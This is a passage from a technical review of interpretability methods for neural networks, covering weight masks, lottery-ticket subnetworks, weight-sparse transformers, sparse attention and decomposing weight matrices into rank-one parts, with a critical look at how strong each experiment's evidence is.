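A method that could never detect sharing would give the same result. To rule this out, the researchers copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

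Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", then trained a mask on a subset where "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did much worse on combinations like "jump twice", which the full network had learned. They conclude that the network had separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule. But the penalty removes any weights that aren't needed for the subset. If the network contained both a general rule and a shortcut that used fewer weights and worked on the subset, the mask would keep the shortcut.

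### Masks over random weights

As with masks over connections, training a mask over weights may construct something new instead of finding what the network already does. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found small subnetworks that could match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original random weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that masking could make a random network perform far better than chance, even with its weights unchanged. These masks, called supermasks, reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10%.

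Later masks did much better. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan et al., 2019) found a subnetwork in a large image classifier with random weights that matched a trained ResNet-34 on the ImageNet benchmark. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao et al., 2021) built a translation model by applying different masks to a single random layer. With pretrained word vectors, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one test.

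A mask can do this because a large random network contains many combinations of weights. Suppose a task needs a weight of 0.5, and a random network has four parallel paths with weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.35 and 0.2. Keeping the first, second and fourth gives a total of 0.5. If the task needs −0.25, the mask can keep the second and third. Each extra path doubles the number of subsets, so a modest number of paths can closely approximate any weight in a given range.

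In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach and colleagues were the first to prove that a large enough random network can be pruned to approximate any given ReLU network. Pensia and colleagues later tightened the bound on the random network's size. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), it needs to be only O(log(nl)) times wider and twice as deep as a target network of width n and depth l. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proof to transformers. According to *Double-Scoring* (2026), it is no longer in doubt that such subnetworks exist, and the remaining problem is to find them efficiently.

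Trained weights make it even easier for a mask to produce a new function. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) cites work by Mallya and colleagues, who taught an image classifier new tasks just by masking its weights. A subnetwork's high accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the original network already performed the function.

### Repeating the search on random networks

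One control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Cao and colleagues used this control with BERT, an early Google language model. Their subnetwork probe is an alternative to ordinary probes, which may learn the task by themselves. It masks BERT's own weights and trains only an output layer on top. In the main experiments, each mask value covers all the weights of one neuron.

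| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Ordinary | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Ordinary | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places etc. | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Ordinary | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe found more in the trained model on every task. Cao and colleagues also conclude that it is less able to learn a task on its own, but the evidence is weaker. Only one of the six comparisons on random models shows a large difference, and the other five are within three points. The gap between trained and random models is convincing for sentence structure but small for parts of speech, because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech.

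A random network is also a lenient comparison, because it lacks the useful parts from which a mask could assemble something new.

### Ablating the subnetwork

A stronger test is to remove the subnetwork and check that the network loses this function and keeps others. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) trained image models to pick the odd one out of four pictures. The other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. A network could compute "inside" and "touching" separately, or recognise only the combination. If it computes them separately, a subnetwork for "inside" should do better on examples that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "touching". With that subnetwork ablated, the network should do better on the "touching" examples.

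Many of the trained networks showed this pattern, including language models trained on similar grammar puzzles. The researchers then repeated the procedure on random networks and still found subnetworks that computed one rule and not the other. Subnetworks from the trained ResNet-50 image classifiers were not significantly more selective than those from random ones in any of six comparisons. Ablation distinguished trained from random networks better, with significantly different effects in three of the six comparisons for ResNet-50 and in all four for BERT-Small. In the random ResNet-50, ablation reduced accuracy on both rules to chance.

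The same three researchers changed the training objective in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023). They trained a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block to make the block's outputs cluster by some intermediate value, such as whether the subject is plural, instead of training it to give the right answer. They tested the method on a small transformer that computes a² + b modulo 113, which doesn't require b². Ordinary probes decoded b² perfectly, because it follows from b. The masked block reached only 54.9%, where chance was 50%, so the mask had not created the missing computation.

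Yet ablating this failed b² subnetwork still destroyed the model's performance. Damage alone therefore doesn't show what a subnetwork does, so the test must also show that another function survives. In a model trained on two tasks, ablating neurons specific to the first left 3.2% accuracy on that task and 28.1% on the second. Ablating neurons specific to the second left 4.8% on that task and 48% on the first. Both results suggest only partial separation between the tasks.

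In GPT-2 small, ablating the neurons found in the sixth layer's attention made the model worse at verb agreement, while ablating random sets of the same size did not. The search found no such circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, and the paper cautions that a failed search doesn't prove that a computation is absent.

Csordás and colleagues checked more directly whether masking changes the computation. They applied a mask to only the early or only the late layers. If masking had created a new method, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer work together. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network for the double additions, which may have combined several redundant routes that the mask cut in half. They also chose functions from the network's original training data, so that keeping the existing solution would normally be the easiest option.

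### Limiting what a mask can learn

Researchers can also use a mask with fewer values. Cao and colleagues measure a mask's capacity as one bit per value. Masking every weight in BERT separately takes tens of millions of bits, while masking whole weight matrices takes 72. With 72 bits, the subnetwork probe still did well on parts of speech and sentence structure, whereas the ordinary probe's accuracy had already fallen sharply at about 20,000 bits. The bit count excludes the output layer, which is also trained. A mask over whole matrices also loses the fine detail that distinguishes weight masks from unit masks.

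A mask that keeps few weights can still encode a lot of information. Specifying which 1.87% of GPT-2 small's roughly 85 million masked weights to keep takes about 11 million bits, while each example of the Mary and John task has only two possible answers, so recording the right one takes at most one bit. Testing on new examples can reveal memorisation, but it can't show whether a general solution was already in the network or was created by the mask.

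### Masking weights and connections together

Yu and colleagues developed DiscoGP, which learns one mask for the weights and another for the connections between heads and MLPs. They compared it with masking only the weights or only the connections in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task.

| What the mask covers | Weights kept | Connections kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
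| Weights | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Connections | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

The joint mask gives a much simpler diagram without losing accuracy. The last column is less informative than it looks, because DiscoGP's training objective pushes the rest of the model towards guessing. That column also doesn't test whether other functions still work.

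Yu and colleagues then compared masks for different tasks. Two pronoun tasks, one on number and one on gender, shared 18% of their combined connections but only 0.9% of their weights. The researchers suggest that weights store information while connections direct its use. Supporting this would require knowing how much two masks for the same task overlap. Chen and colleagues later ran DiscoGP's connection masks 20 times on the Mary and John task, changing only the random seed. The circuits averaged 987 connections, and only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

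Weight masks can be more stable than this. On pairs of image categories, Csordás and colleagues found that masks from two runs overlapped by 93% on average. In one of Lepori and colleagues' image models, three masks for "inside" shared at least 96% of their combined weights in every layer, but three masks for the number of shapes shared between 13% and 52%.

### Work since 2025

Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used small models. Some later work applies the same methods to new questions. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses subnetwork probing to study how transformers handle new combinations of familiar parts, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models.

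*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) starts from an earlier method for masking the weights behind particular knowledge, but masks attention heads and neurons instead. It looks for the units a model needs in order to use one fact in one task. Intervening on them should leave the same fact intact in other tasks, and other facts intact in the same task. This is a more demanding version of the survival test because the functions that must survive are very similar to the one under study.

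*Weight Patching* (2026) gives a reason to keep studying weights despite these difficulties. Replacing a module's activation can show that the module matters, but not that its own weights implement the capability, because the module may only pass on what earlier modules computed. The paper therefore intervenes on the weights themselves.

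## Training models with few connections

Weight masks start from a network whose weights are almost all nonzero, and even a successful mask can keep more than a million of them. Researchers can instead force most weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers this way. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then pruned the models to find a circuit for each of 20 tasks.

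### Keeping only the largest weights

The models closely resemble GPT-2 and are trained to predict Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. After every training step, the researchers keep the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and −0.05 and the limit was two, they would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. The next update applies to every weight, including those set to zero, so a zero can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. The researchers keep all the weights at first, then steadily reduce the number they keep over the first half of training.

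This rule limits the number of nonzero weights but not the size of the matrices, so the researchers can widen a model without adding nonzero weights. Doing so improved the model's predictions and made its circuits smaller. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width also made the circuits smaller but worsened the predictions.

The models still include a dense table, which adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't need to memorise common token pairs. The researchers also allow only about one in four activations to be nonzero in most places in the model.

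### Smaller circuits

Each task is a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string. For each task, the researchers trained a mask over the model's nodes to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They mean-ablated all nodes outside the circuit.

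The sparse model's circuits had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. The ratio was similar at other target losses. The circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. In the necessity test, ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

Counting connections can exaggerate the benefit, because any group of nodes in a sparse model has few connections. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned trained image classifiers to 70% and 90% sparsity and retrained them to recover accuracy. Circuits in the pruned models had fewer weights than the original model's, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth at 90%, but slightly more nodes.

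Training a model to be sparse seems to do more than this. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment on models trained on simple stories and counted the nodes in each circuit. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

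### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and one that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in four steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. They write to separate entries of the residual stream.
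2. At the final token, an attention head in layer 10 looks for tokens where the quote detector is active, so it attends to the opening quote.
3. The same head copies the value for the type of quote to the final token.
4. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote.

For example, suppose the head's attention score is 8 for the opening quote and 0 for each of 49 other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening quote e⁸ / (e⁸ + 49), or about 98% of the attention. If the type is +1 or −1 at the quote and 0 everywhere else, the final token receives +0.98 or −0.98.

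OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the model fails at the task without these few connections. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels (single entries of a head's internal vectors) have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues therefore think a researcher could find such a circuit by following connections, without any examples of the task. Some of the circuit's nodes also keep the same meaning across all the training text. For example, one output of the attention head is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

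### Counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In a nested list such as "[[1, 2", the model should close both levels. The circuit marks each opening bracket in the residual stream. A head in layer 2 then attends evenly to the whole context, so its output is the average of these marks. The model uses this average to measure nesting depth.

A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, a learned term that absorbs attention when no token has a high score. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If the average is high enough, the head writes a signal for two closing brackets.

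An average is a poor measure of depth because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the head's threshold is 0.07. A 20-token flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05, and a 20-token nested list with two has an average of 0.10, so the model classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05 and the model classifies it as flat.

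From this account, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make errors on long nested lists, and that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would make it treat a later flat list as nested. Both predictions held in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and the errors on long lists closely followed the activation that represents depth. Dense models of similar capability also made errors on longer lists.

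The explanation is less complete than the one for strings. The researchers removed parts they considered redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217, so this circuit would probably be hard to find without examples of the task. A third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, is also only partly understood. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

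### Why the prediction is stronger evidence

A sufficiency score measures how well a circuit does the task its mask was trained on, but training a mask can construct a new way to do a task. Drori tested this by pruning for a behaviour the full model doesn't have, predicting "is" after a sentence with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

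Drori also pruned one model 100 times on prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in these prompts always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs. But on prompts where both people had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

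The bracket prediction avoids this problem because it concerns the unpruned model and new inputs, which the mask was not fitted to. A prediction based on a wrong account of the mechanism could easily have failed. The prediction also specified an unusual error, whereas many different mechanisms would give the right answer on ordinary lists. However, the result doesn't confirm every connection in the diagram, and it is weaker evidence about the dense models, which may average brackets too or may have trouble with long lists for another reason.

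Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method rather than sparse training itself. Most of the experiments used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits, and Drori suspects that the mean ablation that OpenAI used would have been more faithful.

### Explaining single weights

Another way to avoid fitting a circuit to one task is to study what each weight does across all the training text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this for the OpenAI model and one of Drori's sparse models. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the next-token predictions changed most. A language model then read the surrounding text and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each predicting where the weight matters.

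They tested each function in two ways. For the recovery check, they restored the weight only where the function said it mattered. If L₀ is the original loss, L₁ the loss with the weight ablated everywhere and L_f the loss after this partial restoration, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

For the inverse check, they restored the weight at all the other tokens, which should undo little of the loss increase. To pass, a function needed a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it could select no more than half of all tokens. Suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight at the selected tokens lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it at the other tokens instead lowers the loss to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2, so the function meets both thresholds.

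The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights for which a function passed each test. The last column shows results for the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
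| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's main range for sparse models is 12% to 31%, but Drori's sparse model scores below 12% on the strictest test. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, though the four models stayed in the same order. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models arises because single weights in dense models rarely have a large effect, and small effects are hard to measure. But sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

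One weight in the OpenAI model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and separate weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A label such as "detects numbers" would not show this difference. The functions predict when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They mostly depend on one to three neighbouring tokens, so they would miss, for example, a weight that matters only inside an open string.

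Most of the sparse weights still have no explanation that passes the strictest test, and not all the neurons are simple. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) released a public viewer for the OpenAI model's MLPs, which they caution is not fully validated. One neuron in the viewer is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function name "sorted".

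### Cost and size

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying circuits, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights efficiently. Training also computes gradients for all the weights that are zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but consider training a frontier model this way infeasible.

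They also found it hard to keep circuits simple when scaling models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge a year later. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small with about 27 million nonzero weights. Its circuits failed the necessity test on two of four tasks.

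Limiting activations more strictly may produce interpretable neurons with less compute. In the story-writing model from *Sparse Transformer*, where each MLP keeps only eight neurons active, automatic descriptions predicted a neuron's activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In tests on 15 further prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction. According to a curve fitted to 35 small models, reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires an MLP only about 2.3 times wider to keep the loss the same. It isn't clear whether this holds for large models.

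### Bridges to dense models

The most capable models are dense, so a sparse model is most useful if it also helps explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to do well and badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds. But the models could still use different mechanisms to produce these similar outputs.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and 75% sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to write steps in simple logical proofs, then compared their circuits directly. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer, type of component and role in the tasks, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. On problems that both models solved, the overlap was 0.163 (1 means identical sets), compared with 0.155 for random selection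 weighted by the same scores. In one detailed example, the two models followed a similar route from input to output using different components, so they may still share a mechanism at a coarser level.

Gao and colleagues try to make the correspondence part of training. They take an existing dense model and train a sparse one alongside it, with a bridge before every attention part and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder f_i, which translates the dense model's activations h_i into the sparse model's activations s_i, and a decoder g_i, which translates back. One term in the training objective measures the translation errors:

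Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(h_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), h_i)]

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Even if the bridges translate accurately at each point, the layers between them could compute different things, so the researchers also run hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. They train the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP parts, which can be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways, but they train only on the hybrids that switch models once.

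They tested the bridges by changing one activation in a sparse model and translating that change into the dense model. On text with a double-quoted string, they shifted the activation for quote type towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the other test, they changed an activation that identifies lines that should end in a colon because they begin with "if", "while" or "except". This made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

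These results are preliminary because both tests used the same four-layer dense model and activations chosen by hand. They show that the bridges can translate a meaningful direction, but the difference between average activations can also steer a model without revealing its mechanism. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected error in the dense model it was trained to match. To reduce the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on important topics, such as deception or refusal.

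### Sparser attention in existing models

Researchers have scaled sparsity in the connections between tokens much further. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of these connections in a trained model, leaving the weights dense. They add a gate for each pair of tokens in each attention head. A closed gate stops that head from passing any information between the two tokens. The gate is open with probability σ(q · k), where q is the later token's query and k is the earlier token's key. They then train the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping its loss close to a chosen target.

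In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of the attention connections remained active, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the tasks tested on this model and GPT-2, circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. The method therefore works on far larger models than weight-sparse training does, and it doesn't require training from scratch. But it explains the altered model rather than the original, and it doesn't make the MLP neurons less polysemantic.

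## Splitting a trained model's weights into simpler parts

Weight decomposition rewrites each weight matrix of an existing model as a sum of simple parts. The usual part is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two vectors. It measures how far the input x points along one vector, v, and writes that multiple of the other vector, u. The whole matrix then computes

W x ≈ Σ_c u_c (v_c · x)

A rank-one part of a weight matrix W can spread over all of its entries, so it can represent a computation that doesn't line up with particular neurons or attention heads, whereas a weight mask can only keep or delete individual entries. But a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and most of them are unrelated to how the network works. The methods differ mainly in the extra conditions they use to choose a split.

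### Adversarial parameter decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of the weights that the model can do without on most inputs. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), follows two earlier ones that some of the same researchers tried mainly on toy models. Each part in attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) had a value for every weight in the network, so it took up as much memory as the network itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) switched to rank-one parts and tested them by ablating random combinations. VPD adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

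A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. If the parts don't add up to the original matrix, a leftover matrix makes up the difference, and training pushes this leftover towards zero.

A separate neural network, trained at the same time, gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Each part is then multiplied by a mask value

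m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the strength is 0.7. Training runs the model with these masked matrices and minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions. Some values of r are random, and others come from an optimiser that searches for the largest divergence.

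Two penalties keep the importances low. One applies to every part that matters on a token. The other is larger for one part that matters on half of all tokens than for two parts combined that each matter on a quarter, which favors putting unrelated functions in separate parts.

### Cancelling parts

To see why the masks have to cover every combination, suppose a method splits a weight of 2 into the parts 2, 5 and −5 and marks only the first as important.

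| Parts kept | Sum |
|---|---|
| All three | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 |
| 2 and −5 | −3 |

This split would pass a test that removes all the unimportant parts together, even though its last two parts are arbitrary. Removing only one of those two changes the result, so both count as important under VPD's stricter test.

Random masks can also miss the problem. With random strengths r₁ and r₂, the error is 5(r₁ − r₂), which averages about 1.7 in size and can reach 5. With 100 such pairs, the random errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 20, but the worst combination of strengths gives 500. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversarial search, training produced decompositions for which some permitted masks made the predictions worse than random.

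The strict test also rules out memorisation. A decomposition could have a separate part for each training example, built to give the right output on that example and marked as unimportant on all the others. Keeping only the important part would reproduce every output, but the parts would only form a lookup table. This decomposition fails the strict test because the masks also switch on parts that belong to other examples, which makes the outputs wrong.

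An unrestricted search would be too strict a test, however. In a network with superposition, unused computations each add a little noise, some positive and some negative. An optimiser could remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, which would change the output without exposing a real fault. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimiser use the same r for a given part across a batch of texts.

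### A four-layer language model

The researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The table shows the model's loss with different masks. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

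| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts add up to nearly the whole model, but the model loses much of its ability when it runs with only the few marked as important for each input.

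The adversarial test results are more worrying. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among all tokens in the vocabulary would give about 8. The optimiser could change only parts that were supposed to be unimportant, so some combinations of these parts clearly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers are likely to make, but they expect better training could make it considerably more robust.

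### Transcoders trained for the same objective

In the first comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than ordinary and cross-layer transcoders did, whether the researchers measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, which the comparison also measured, whereas transcoders are normally trained on the output of each layer.

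They therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions too, and VPD's lead disappeared. They gave some transcoders the original model's activations as input, and others the activations that resulted from replacing the earlier layers, including any errors. Then they tested each kind both ways. These are the increases in loss for ordinary transcoders and VPD:

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
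|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which helped only under the conditions they were trained for. An accurate imitation of each MLP would have done about equally well in both tests. VPD's stability is therefore better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than its lead in the first comparison is.

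The count of active parts also excludes the network that selects them. That network's listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It receives activations from every layer and every token, including later tokens, while a transcoder computes its features from the input to one layer. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, training directly on the parts marked as important could easily reproduce the outputs almost perfectly without showing that the parts were right. The random and adversarial masks are meant to prevent this.

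VPD avoids feature splitting better than transcoders do. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, while transcoders used almost all the features they were given. However, VPD's parts vary a lot between random seeds. When the researchers matched each part with its closest counterpart from another run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the vectors u and v separately and 0.28 for the rank-one matrices they form. The decoder directions of ordinary transcoders had an average similarity of 0.81 with the usual training objective and 0.44 when the transcoders were trained on final predictions. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

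### Attention, circuits and edits

Because VPD works on any weight matrix, it can also break attention into parts, which most transcoder circuits leave unexplained. A head's score for an earlier token is then a sum with one term for each pair of a query part and a key part. In the model's second attention layer, only 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use, giving 720 possible pairs.

One pair favours recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other query parts had very little effect. A search over whole heads would have split this mechanism across several heads.

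Small circuits of VPD parts can still be misleading. On a prompt with an unclosed angle bracket, 14 parts predicted the closing bracket when everything else was removed, but the prediction failed completely under adversarial masks. For a shorter version of the prompt, a circuit found using adversarial masks had 162 parts. The 14-part circuit shows some of the main pathways but leaves out much of the mechanism.

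They also tried editing the model by hand. They chose to edit how it completes emoticons because a few parts seemed to handle this alone. One part was active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, so they changed its output vector to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but finetuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Finetuning on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more.

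### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan and colleagues use a different condition to choose among the possible splits. Their method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), approximates a matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zero:

h W ≈ h A B = Σ_i (h · a_i) b_i

Here h is the input, a_i is a column of A and b_i is a row of B. Each pair forms a rank-one unit that reads from a limited number of input entries and writes to a limited number of output entries. SWD has no importance network and normally uses all units on every input. To find a circuit, the researchers rank the units by attribution and mean-ablate those outside it.

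They choose the number of nonzero entries in advance, then adjust A and B in turn to minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over a small sample of activations. They can also fit the weights without any text, which matches the matrix itself more closely. But when the factors are very sparse, this raises the model's loss more, because some of the accuracy is in directions that the activations rarely take.

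For the main comparison, they replaced the second matrix of one MLP in each of several models. They compared SWD with transcoders and a variant of VPD, using versions whose effects on the model's loss differed by at most 0.001. The table shows how many tokens each method used.

| Model | SWD | Transcoders | VPD variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | 2 million | 4.2 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 25 million | 17 million |
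| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | 67–134 million | 200 million |

SWD used less than 1% of the data in every case. Its circuits also reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections on four tasks in GPT-2 and three in the Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-27B, both the wider transcoder and the VPD variant narrowly missed the 0.001 limit.

The results provide little evidence about VPD itself. The original version was excluded because its loss was still too far from the model's after 1.6 billion tokens. The variant was trained to reproduce the replaced matrix's output using only the parts marked as important. Its objective doesn't include adversarial masks, which are VPD's main safeguard.

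### Counting edges

Yan and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its edges, which are the nonzero entries in its units' read and write vectors. This measure favours SWD. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a unit with dense vectors counts as 3,840 edges. With half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, 768 SWD units average 1,536 edges each. A circuit of dense units would therefore have 2.5 times as many edges as an SWD circuit with the same number of units.

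On the task about years, one transcoder circuit had 48 features and 184,320 edges. A sparser version of SWD needed 12,303 edges, or about 16 units at its average of 768 edges per unit. The 15-fold difference in edges would therefore come from using about a third as many units, each with a fifth as many edges. This version of SWD also fell outside the limit for matched loss.

Counting nonzero weights is reasonable for tracing which neurons a unit connects to. It is less relevant for working out how many things need explaining, because a dense vector can have one clear meaning. For example, a transcoder feature for semicolons in citations is no harder to understand if its decoder vector has 768 nonzero entries.

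In GPT-2, SWD also did better when the researchers counted units instead of edges. To test whether any split into rank-one units would have worked, they tried two exact factorisations with dense vectors, one based on random directions. Both needed more edges than SWD. They were competitive in number of units on the Mary and John task and at low necessity targets for completing Python documentation, but SWD usually needed fewer units. Sparse connections therefore seem to help, but less than the edge counts suggest.

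Transcoders are also rarely used to replace only the second matrix of an MLP. When Yan and colleagues used one to replace the whole MLP in GPT-2, SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and number of units.

High sufficiency scores are also easier to reach with their definition than with the earlier one, because theirs doesn't subtract the performance that remains when every unit is ablated. Much of it can remain, because only one matrix is replaced and the rest of the model is intact. If the model's logit difference were 4.0 normally and 3.6 with all the matrix's units ablated, an empty circuit would score 0.90. In one test of the version fitted without data, three units scored 0.96 on the documentation task. Necessity scores are more informative here, because an empty circuit would score 0.

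### A sparse copy of GPT-2 small

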